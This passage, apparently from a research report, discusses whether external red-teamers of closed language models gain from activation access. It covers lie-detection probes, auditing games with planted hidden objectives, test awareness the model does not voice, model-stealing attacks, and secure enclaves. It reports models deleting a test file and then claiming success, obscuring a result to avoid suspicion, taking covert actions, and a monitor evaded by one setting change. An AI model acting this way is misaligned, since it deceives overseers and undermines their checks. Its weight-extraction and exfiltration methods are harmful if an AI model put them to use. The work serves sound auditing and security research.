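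More seriously, the same probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tried them on three other kinds of lies. The model either denies knowing the answer to a question from a user who has stated a harmful purpose, chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, or claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the original kind of lie and 0.67 on the new ones. On the changed answers it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. The probes did best there with token probabilities and got somewhat worse as the researchers added activations. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes that read activations slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies.

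One plausible explanation is that the activations contained traces of the system prompt that ordered the lie, and the probe learned to detect the order instead of the lying. The Llama results fit this explanation, since the drop was smallest on the false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie.

When red-teamers look for failures that nobody has described, their task is more like detecting the new lies than the original ones. Feature coverage avoids this weakness because it doesn't learn from labeled examples of a failure. For the same reason, a trained probe's AUROC of 0.98 is not evidence that feature coverage works.

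### When outputs are enough

In a second audit, Goyal and colleagues imagined a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small binary classifiers. To falsify an answer, they used the nearest input that the classifier put in the other class with similar confidence. Given only the reported class, which doesn't reveal the input that produced it, the probe stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries.

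The classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, bringing the total to about 0.69. The first layer probably helped because it holds information about the input that later layers discard. These classifiers have only five inputs and three hidden layers, so the figures don't reliably show what an auditor would need with a language model, but relying on outputs alone fails regardless of model size.

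The third audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0] |

Here f(x) is the prediction for a person with features x, and a marks the person's group. Access to the internals reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. We would expect this from Cen and Alur's argument, because the formula uses only outputs. An auditor who wants a better estimate should ask for more queries.

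Red-teaming partly resembles both of these audits. If a model explains how to break into a house, a judge can recognize the failure from the text alone, so activations can help only with finding the prompt. If a model lies about what it knows, a tester may need the activations to recognize the failure, because the same words could be honest or dishonest. The case for access is therefore stronger for deception than for harmful instructions, although the tests on new kinds of lies show that the available detectors are still unreliable.

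### Finding a planted flaw

An auditing game tests a whole investigation instead of a single detector. The organizers train a model to have a hidden flaw and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known game. Its model had learned to pursue reward hacking, which is getting high scores in training by unintended means, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that failed had only an API.

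That is suggestive, but four teams and one model are very little evidence. The training data also complicates the comparison, because a team that can search the documents from which a model learned its objective may find that objective without reading any activations. A second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, concerned sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

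*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later tested the model from the first game with AI agents instead of human teams. Some agents received descriptions of the model's activations from a natural language autoencoder, the pair of models described earlier that turns an activation into words and back. These agents found the root cause of the model's behavior more often than agents with the baseline tools. They could also succeed without the training data, which makes this better evidence that internals themselves help. However, both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the target model, so an external tester could not build one for a closed model without the developer's help.

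*AuditBench* is a much larger comparison, and its results are less favorable to reading internals. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each run, the agent made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and it succeeded if any guess matched the planted behavior.

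| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent has the model continue raw text instead of chatting. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper model writes varied prompts for these methods and runs them all at once. Without the helper, none of the three methods did better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain seems to come from trying many different prompts. A coverage-guided search would also provide variety, but it would have to beat this simpler approach.

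Sheshadri and colleagues tested five tools that use internals, including SAE features and activation oracles. On the easiest group of models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, their average was 3.5 or 3.8 percentage points below that of ordinary chat, depending on how the behavior had been planted. One would hope for the opposite, since internals should be most useful when a model is good at hiding something. But the black-box tools also helped little on the hardest group, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

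SAE features helped little overall but a lot in one case. Some models had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation when they discussed specific laws. With ordinary chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. Activation oracles raised the figure to 14, while prefilling and text completion with the helper each raised it to 15 without using activations.

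Another planted behavior was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. None of the tools that read or changed internals helped the agent find it, but the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it sampled the user's next message with the helper. The target model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. The SAE tool used activations from 50 generic prompts, and a behavior that depends on who is asking may well not show up in those activations.

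*AuditBench* applies only partly to activation-guided red-teaming, because its SAE tool gave the agent a report on a fixed set of prompts and didn't choose new prompts according to the features they activated. The poor result is evidence against that way of using an SAE, but coverage-guided search remains untested. The SAE was also Goodfire's public one for the ordinary Llama model, so it may have had no feature for what the later training added.

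The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence. When a model had learned to hard-code the answers to programming tests, the SAE tool listed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents become more capable. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which is well short of the best models now available, so a stronger agent could give quite different results.

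Some sets of tools also used more tokens in total than others, because the 25,000-token limit covers only what the agent writes, not the helper's prompts or the target's many extra replies. To use the successful black-box methods on a closed model, a tester would need an interface that, unlike a chat window, accepts raw text or lets the tester write part of the reply. A developer could provide that without sharing any activations, and on this evidence it might be more useful to testers than access to activations.

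*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits in which an agent has 15 turns to find a bias planted in a model, and each request to a tool that reads internals uses two of those turns. Without those tools, the agent's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how readily the model put its bias into words. Outside testing works well on models that do this readily, and a tester would want activations for the rest.

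### Awareness that the model does not mention

The clearest case of activations revealing something absent from the text is a model's awareness that it is being tested. In its argument for white-box access, Apollo Research cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time and spoken awareness only 0.8% of the time. In its system card, the developer's report on a new model, Anthropic reports that 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behavioral tests showed awareness in some form, and that the model didn't mention it in most of these cases. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous and 83% showed no sign of awareness. Apollo's two figures add up to 7.3%, slightly less than the card's total. By either count, a tester who read only the model's words would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic detected.

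About 29% of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. This is higher than the share of turns because a single turn is enough to count the whole conversation. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its own staff's use of the model for coding. Seven of them, roughly 0.3%, showed unspoken awareness, so the method doesn't find it everywhere.

Anthropic measured this with an activation verbalizer, the half of a natural language autoencoder that turns activations into words. The verbalizer described the activations at the start of each of the model's turns, and another model judged whether each description mentioned a test. Anthropic also tried a probe that compares activations on prompts that explicitly say the situation is a test with activations on prompts that don't. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the descriptions, which is a reason not to put much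 weight on the exact percentages.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements changed as expected in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Descriptions of its activations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the evaluations to be more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 coding transcripts from real use, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions contain many false claims about details of the text, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than any single statement.

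A model's awareness that it is being tested can hide a failure, though it is not a failure itself. When Anthropic weakened the directions linked to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model misbehaved moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with misuse. It still misbehaved less than an unmodified Opus 4.6. Apollo reports a larger effect in o3, from a project with OpenAI. Removing thoughts about being tested from the model's chain of thought raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such thoughts in another comparison lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. That experiment required permission to edit the chain of thought, but not access to activations.

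These readings are most useful to a red-teamer for deciding how far to trust a reassuring result. If the model behaved well in 1,000 tests and the activations suggest that it recognized 300 of them as tests, the other 700 are better evidence of how it will behave in use. In the system card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic still describes awareness of evaluation as significant and "not always verbalized".

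The Mythos Preview card also shows that an SAE can miss what another method detects. During training, the model deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify test files, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspects that its SAEs were too small to have learned one. Feature coverage measured with those SAEs would have missed the model's awareness of a grader.

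An active feature can also be ambiguous. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that it wasn't supposed to have. Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, expecting more of this behavior, but the model often refused to continue. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. If a red-teamer finds a prompt that strongly activates the feature, the model might be about to refuse it.

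### From explaining failures to finding them

In several of Anthropic's examples, people or automated monitors noticed strange behavior first, and researchers then read the activations to explain it. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested the model had inferred from little evidence that the user's first language was Russian. These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

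Activations can also help to separate an accident from a deliberate act. In another case, Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the mistake was accidental. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model widened the margin of error in its report to make the result look less exact. The model had already written in its reasoning that the result should not look implausibly precise, so the activations mostly added detail about when the mistake turned into a cover-up.

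Explaining a known failure is valuable, but it differs from red-teaming. Auditors in an auditing game know that there is something to find, and training a probe requires examples of the failure it should detect. A red-teamer testing a new model may have neither that knowledge nor those examples. Testing whether activations help in this setting would require running two searches with the same target and resources, giving only one access to activations, and counting the failures each finds.

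Ren and colleagues' study of neuron coverage comes closest to answering this question. Each method generated 10,000 variations from 1,000 ordinary texts, and the researchers counted how many variations a language model misclassified. Random changes produced 1,589 errors, and a search that kept variations which activated new neurons produced 1,604. Searches using two other measures, which look for neurons outside their normal range, produced 1,815 and 1,801. A search combining all three measures produced 2,045, which is 29% more errors than random changes and an increase of 4.56 percentage points in the error rate. The combined search also reduced the quality of translations and summaries more than random changes did. Coverage was useful for guiding test generation, but only weakly so unless the researchers combined several measures.

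Both searches tested the same number of inputs, but the combined search took about 265 seconds longer because it also measured coverage. At its rate of success, the random search would need about 12,870 inputs to find 2,045 errors, or 2,870 more than it had. Coverage therefore saves time only if each of those extra inputs takes longer than about 0.09 seconds to test. A small classifier can be faster than that, but a large model writing a long answer takes much longer, so the same gain would save more time on a modern chatbot. The gain may not carry over, however, because Ren and colleagues tested older models and ordinary mistakes, and coverage takes longer to measure on long outputs.

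Their baseline also leaves the main question open because it is a random search, which doesn't use the model's outputs. A competent outside tester would keep the prompts that came closest to working, or use a helper model to produce varied prompts, as in *AuditBench*. Ren and colleagues showed that a search guided by neuron activations is better than a random one, but they did not test whether it is better than a search guided by the model's outputs. None of the other experiments described here makes that comparison for a search guided by SAE features.

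A fair test would give both searches the same program for writing prompts, the same judge and the same computing time. It should count distinct failures, since 500 rewordings of one successful prompt add little to the original. The computing time for the activation-guided search should include building its dictionary. Collecting activations for a billion training tokens means running the model on as much text as two million prompts of 500 tokens each, which is 200 times the 10,000-prompt search in the earlier example. If only one search used the dictionary, the tester without activations should get two million extra prompts. If 200 searches shared it, that tester should get 10,000 extra prompts per search, and the activation-guided search would have to find more failures with 10,000 prompts than the other search found with 20,000.

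## What activation readings could leak, and how the leak can be limited

Developers withhold activations mainly because they fear that readings would help someone copy their models. Training a frontier model takes months of engineering and an enormous amount of computation, but anyone who copies the resulting file can skip that work. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that the trained model is many providers' entire product, so a competitor with stolen weights could offer the same service at almost no additional cost. A thief could also train away the model's refusals, and the developer would have no way to take the model back.

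Giving outsiders access has led to a leak before. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). Even a trustworthy tester can create a risk, because an intruder who steals the tester's password gets the same access.

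The LLaMA researchers had the weights. A tester who receives only readings would have to work backwards from them, which is much harder. But developers can reasonably reply that methods for doing this improve. Readings that look harmless when they are released might be enough for an attack that someone invents later. Something similar has happened with token probabilities, which reveal less than activations do.

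### How token probabilities exposed a model's last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered part of several commercial models using only what a public API returned. In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector h by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary:

ℓ = Wh

ℓ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, many more than h has, but it contains no more information than h. Suppose the tiny model from the locksmith example, whose vectors have four entries, has a vocabulary of ten tokens, so each prompt produces ten scores. An attacker who collects the scores for four different prompts will normally find that the scores for every later prompt are weighted sums of those four lists. The attacker can then tell that h has four entries without ever seeing h.

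The attacker stacks the score lists for many prompts into a table Q and computes its rank, the largest number of rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. With enough prompts, the rank normally equals the length of h. The attacker can also factor Q to obtain WG, the last layer's weight matrix W multiplied by an unknown square matrix G. This reveals the whole layer except for which coordinates the model uses for h.

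Carlini and colleagues recovered this matrix for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that their vectors have 1,024 and 2,048 entries. They also found the vector length of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost under $2,000. The API returned only a few token probabilities at a time, but it also let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two functions, they could work out the full list.

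The matrix is a small part of a model. In the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 0.4% of the parameters. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report that the queries the attack relied on are no longer available for major models. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, outsiders can also use the same structure in the outputs to detect when a developer has updated a model.

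Carlini and colleagues explain that older methods for recovering entire networks fail on production language models partly because these models are far larger, contain attention layers the methods can't handle, and return outputs of limited precision. Activation readings would weaken some of that protection because an attacker would see many numbers from inside the network instead of a few from its output.

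### What each kind of reading reveals

Activation readings could leak the model's weights, details of its architecture, secrets about its training, or its behavior, which a competitor can train another model to imitate. The risk depends on what the host returns to testers.

| Possible loss | Raw activations | Feature strengths | Count of new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Material for imitating part of the model | Nearly the same if the tester has the dictionary, less otherwise | Very little |
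| Architecture | The vector length, and the number of layers if testers can read any of them | The size of the dictionary | Almost nothing |
| Training secrets | Hidden instructions, possibly hints about training data | The subjects of hidden instructions | Very little |
| Behavior | An extra target for an imitator to match | A rougher target | Almost nothing |

These entries are mostly inferred from how the readings work, since the published attacks rarely use SAE features. But *Gecko* (2026), a design for running private models partly outside protected hardware, warns that exposing intermediate activations, or even statistics about them, may directly help someone train a substitute model.

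The risk of someone copying the weights grows with the number of layers a tester can read. Activations from two neighboring layers show the input and output of the computation between them, so an imitator could work on copying that part separately. Activations from the last layer would supply the coordinates that Carlini and colleagues lacked. A coverage-guided search needs only one layer, so a host can provide activations from a middle layer and refuse requests for the others.

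Whether a short list of feature strengths is much safer to share than raw activations depends on who has the dictionary. A tester who has it can multiply each strength by its feature's direction, as in the locksmith example, and get close to the raw activations, so a developer who hands over both has withheld little. If the host returns strengths and labels but keeps the directions, the tester can't do this calculation.

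Raw activations reveal part of a model's architecture, since a tester can count the entries in a vector. Adding zeros or mixing the entries into a longer vector wouldn't hide the true length, because a tester could still find it by calculating the rank of a large set of vectors. The length matters commercially because it often indicates the model's total size.

Activations can also expose the input text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different activations, and gives a method for recovering the exact prompt. Given the beginning of the prompt, the method tries each possible next token and keeps the one whose activations match the observed ones. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty.

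Leaking the prompt through activations is less of a problem in red-teaming, since the tester wrote the prompt. But the developer may have placed hidden instructions before it. These also affect the activations at the tester's own tokens, so reading those activations could reveal the instructions. If testers read activations from logged customer conversations, they should protect the readings as carefully as the conversations.

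Returning only the names of active features, without their strengths, might not reduce the leak much. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examined image models that send short lists of active values from one computer to another. The positions of those values revealed most of the private information, including people's identities, and the values themselves added little. The study didn't test language models or SAEs, but it is a good reason not to assume that shorter readings are safer.

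Readings are less likely to reveal which texts a developer used for training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that can identify prompts used to train one model to imitate another, but it needs full token probabilities from before and after that training, and labeled examples of prompts inside and outside the training set. External testers would seldom have all of these.

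An imitator can copy a model's behavior without access to its activations. *ADS-C* (2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign that collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude, more than 1,600 times as many as a 10,000-prompt search would produce. Activation readings might make each exchange more useful to an imitator, and *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) reports that existing defenses focus on text and largely ignore richer outputs such as logits. Capping the number of prompts would limit this danger without obstructing an ordinary search.

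### How RUSI rates the risks

Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of outside access for a task force at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and testing organizations. Google supported the project. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates a kind of access high if it is a main route for an attack, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

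| Risk | Access to outputs | Reading internals |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High |
| Working out how the developer built it | Low | Medium |
| Altering the model | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bypassing its safety training | High | Medium |
| Using it to cause real-world harm | Medium | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
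| Access that continues after the test | Medium | Not applicable |

The right-hand column groups activations with weights and architecture, but the reasons for its two high ratings mostly concern weights and architecture. For theft, Hurel and colleagues list copying the weights and stealing the architectural blueprint. For accidental exposure, they mention leaks of architectural innovations and a weight file in badly configured cloud storage. A tester who receives one layer's activations from a hosted model does not hold the weight file and so cannot leak it.

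Elsewhere, Hurel and colleagues place selected activations at a lower level of access than full weights, but the matrix doesn't rate them separately. Under their definitions, hosted activations from one layer would probably deserve a medium rating for theft, because they could help someone imitate the model but wouldn't be the main way to do it. The matrix therefore gives good reason to withhold weights but only weak reason to withhold hosted readings. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and based them on published research, reported incidents and expert judgment, not on tests of how much testers could extract.

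They rate risks and recommend safeguards. The safeguards against theft include secure enclaves, environments that nobody can export data from, logs of each session and background checks on staff.

### Working on the developer's premises

A developer can let testers read raw activations in its offices without letting them take the data away. GovAI argues that this allows deeper access under stronger security than remote testing, which often requires the developer to expose login credentials over the internet. On site, testers can use company computers in a secure room, and the company can check anything they want to take out.

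Other industries already give outsiders restricted access to confidential material. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. In US patent cases, experts may have to read the other side's source code on a secured computer from which they can't remove copies.

Testers could still leak what they remember, such as a vector length or the number of layers, though they couldn't memorize billions of vectors. GovAI is more concerned about what they learn by accident, such as from an overheard conversation or an engineer's informal explanation of how to train a model. It suggests keeping testers away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. GovAI notes that with restrictions this strict, testers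 could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival.

Being on site also helps testers notice things they would miss through a remote interface. During three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee tested the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Changing one setting made these systems misclassify the agents' traffic, so the systems were much less likely to monitor it. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

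Working at the developer's office doesn't guarantee access to the model. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but could not query the model involved, so they couldn't have run its logged text through it again to compute activations.

### Returning less through a hosted interface

A host can avoid most of the leakage by calculating what the tester needs and returning only the result. A coverage-guided search can work with one two-byte count per prompt, or 20 kB for 10,000 prompts. If an intruder replaced every count with a piece of the weights, smuggling out the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model would still take seven million searches. It would take about 110 searches if the host returned feature strengths instead, and fewer than two if it returned raw activations.

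Once someone has broken into the server, it is a realistic concern that they could smuggle data out in activation files. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) shows that permitted activation files can carry hidden data, so checking their format is not enough. A strict limit on the volume of files leaving the server limits the leak however the intruder hides the data, but it is practical only if legitimate readings are small.

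Even with limits on volume, a tester can combine readings. Suppose the host withholds the activations but lets testers upload their own linear probes, each of which returns a weighted sum of a vector's entries. As with token probabilities, enough suitable sums reveal the whole vector, so 8,192 probes could recover one with 8,192 entries. A host that accepts custom probes therefore has to limit how many a tester can run on each prompt, or return only whether each sum exceeds a threshold.

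Boyle and colleagues studied noise as a defense against attacks like Carlini's. They found that independent noise stopped working when the attacker repeated each query about 40 times and averaged the results, which shrinks random errors by a factor of about six. They recommend noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating a prompt always gives the same error.

The same noise would harm an honest tester's search. In the locksmith example, the French prompt activated a new feature with strength 0.8. If the threshold is 0.5 and the noise subtracts 0.4, the search drops the prompt, and repeating the reading would never correct the mistake. Coarser readings, such as a count, are better because the tester knows what information is missing.

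### Secure enclaves and attestation

With a hosted interface, the tester has to trust that the host ran the right model and reported the results honestly. A secure enclave, which runs code on data that the machine's operator cannot read, can replace some of that trust with a check called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in detail.

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
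2. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running that layer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys for encrypted communication.
4. The developer and the tester each send the enclave a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes and the new public key. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
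5. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects. If the software is open source and always builds to an identical file, either party can work out the correct hashes by building it independently.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the tester sends the prompts, both over encrypted connections that only this enclave can read.

The chip encrypts the enclave's memory while the test runs. To break these guarantees, someone would need the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to cooperate, or would need to find a flaw in the hardware or software.

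Attestation shows which software ran, but that software could still send secrets out. Each party therefore needs to inspect the other's code, which may also be secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as those parts can call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

An enclave blocks the ordinary ways of looking inside a running program. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that debugging functions are disabled inside one. To read activations, the developer and tester therefore have to agree in advance on code that captures them, and include it in the software that the enclave attests.

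*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a standard way to do this. Its Evaluation Instrumentation Interface would give testers signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A separate system would control everything leaving the enclave, which would limit how much anyone could extract. The design includes three hardware arrangements that divide trust differently between the parties. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

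Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar system that would allow activation capture, steering, input gradients and analysis of which parts of a model handle each token. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain tested part of the system using enclaves from Tinfoil, which published the account. The test ran vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. With the reading tool on, the enclave protection slowed the model by 33% to 38%.

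The upper figure comes from a more detailed set of measurements, which McCann-Sayles and Verma don't explicitly attribute to GLM-5.1.

| Setup | Without enclave protection | With enclave protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM with the speed-up off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The engine gets this speed-up by replaying recorded GPU operations. vLLM-Lens turns replay off, so the GPU and CPU communicate far more often. The enclave has to encrypt that communication, which increases its overhead. The second row shows that turning off the speed-up accounts for most of the enclave's extra overhead even without the reading tool.

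A host would notice a larger slowdown than the percentages suggest. Reading activations inside an enclave took almost five times as long as running ordinary vLLM outside one, mostly because the speed-up was turned off. Without an enclave, vLLM-Lens's developers measured a slowdown of only about 20%, perhaps because their test handled more requests at once. A tool that keeps the recorded sequence, as OrigaMI does, might avoid much of the slowdown, but nobody has yet reported testing one in an enclave.

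### The Gemini pilots

In August 2026, Google announced the first tests to protect both a developer's proprietary frontier-class model from outside testers and the testers' prompts from the developer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that protecting the prompts prevents the developer from training on them, even by accident.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running in an enclave with a single GPU on Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had processed these prompts before. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined, a nonprofit, wrote the software that coordinated the tests. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation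 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

Trask and colleagues report no access to activations, gradients or any other internals. The testers received the model's outputs and results calculated from them, so these were black-box tests inside secure hardware. The tests show that a large developer will load a proprietary model into an enclave for an outside test, which activation readings would also require. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used only GPT-2 and a public set of biology questions.

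The pilots also fell short of the full procedure. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so the testers couldn't inspect all the code, and AVERI agreed to proceed anyway. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly to check its hashes. Google ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The usual assumption that a cloud company has little reason to cheat is weaker when that company also developed the model.

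Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the hardware does. Larger models will also need enclaves that span many machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a general gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers and auditors have put into practice.

### The risks each safeguard leaves

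| Safeguard | What the developer still risks | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Testers remembering or overhearing secrets | That the company's computers run the real model |
| Hosted interface | Testers combining many small readings | The host's model, dictionary and calculations |
| Secure enclave | Flaws in the chip or in the approved software | The chip manufacturer, the cloud company and the choice of weights |

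Experts disagree about how secure enclaves are. The ICML design treats the technology as ready, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well current versions withstand attack and suggests that new chips may be necessary. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes vulnerabilities and a lack of security certifications but still considers the technology a significant extra layer of defense. An enclave may be enough protection against a curious tester but not against a foreign intelligence service, so it makes sense to also limit what leaves it.

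Attestation covers only what is inside the enclave, so a developer could load a better-behaved version of the model for the tester than the one its customers use. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to a hash of the weights and prove that its public service runs the same file.

Enclaves could also make published results easier to trust. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting signed results in a public registry, and its prototype did this for ordinary benchmarks. A signed record of feature coverage could show which code, prompts and dictionary produced the figure without revealing the activations, but it would not show whether the developer had chosen the relevant features well.

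If a search needs only counts from one layer, a hosted interface with a query limit already protects the weights well, and an enclave would mainly reassure the tester that the counts are genuine. Developers have a much stronger case for requiring an enclave or on-site work when testers want raw activations from many layers. Those readings could help someone imitate the model, and they are so large that a volume limit could not stop someone from smuggling data out in them.

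## What an external tester could do with hosted readings

No developer appears to offer outsiders a hosted interface for coverage-guided search on a closed model, even one that returns only a count per prompt. The closest commercial precedent is Ember, which Goodfire launched in December 2024. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, describes it as a hosted service that let customers directly control a model's features.

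### A constructed test

This example and its numbers are invented. An external tester wants to know whether a closed model gives dangerous instructions. The tester brings 1,000 private prompts and a search program that writes variations of them. The developer provides the model and a dictionary of 50,000 features for one middle layer. For each prompt, the host returns the model's answer and the number of features that no earlier prompt activated. Before the run, the two sides agree on a threshold, a limit of 10,000 prompts, and a rule that only features active on the prompt's own tokens count.

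1. The tester sends the 1,000 private prompts, which activate 20,000 features.
2. The program keeps the 600 prompts that added at least one feature, writes 1,000 variations of them and sends those.
3. It keeps the variations that add features and repeats the process, for nine rounds in total.
4. A second language model screens all 10,000 answers and flags 100. The tester reads those and confirms 30 failures.

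| Stage | Prompts tried | Prompts kept | New features | Coverage so far | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private prompts | 1,000 | 600 | 20,000 | 40% | 4 |
| Rounds 1–3 | 3,000 | 900 | 6,000 | 52% | 11 |
| Rounds 4–6 | 3,000 | 400 | 2,500 | 57% | 9 |
| Rounds 7–9 | 3,000 | 100 | 500 | 58% | 6 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 29,000 | 58% | 30 |

Suppose the model refuses both the locksmith prompt, which is one of the private prompts, and its French version. The French version activates three new features, so the program keeps it. A variation of the French prompt, written as a letter to an apprentice, activates no new features, but the model responds with full instructions. Counting new features helped one step before this failure, by keeping the French prompt in the search.

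In this run, 12 of the 30 failures came from the 2,000 prompts that added features, and 18 came from the 8,000 that added none. Prompts that added features produced failures more often (0.6% against about 0.2%), but a tester who read only the answers to those prompts would have missed most of the failures. The tester should also read a random sample of the 9,900 answers that the second model did not flag, to estimate how many failures it overlooked.

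To show that the counts helped, the tester would still need the fair comparison described earlier, with a second search guided by outputs. An outsider could make that comparison on a closed model with nothing more than counts.

### What richer readings add

In the table below, each level includes everything in the levels above it.

| What the host returns | What the tester can do | What the tester still can't tell |
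|---|---|---|
| Answer and count | Guide the search and report coverage | Which features were new |
| Feature numbers | Keep an independent record and compare runs feature by feature | What the features represent |
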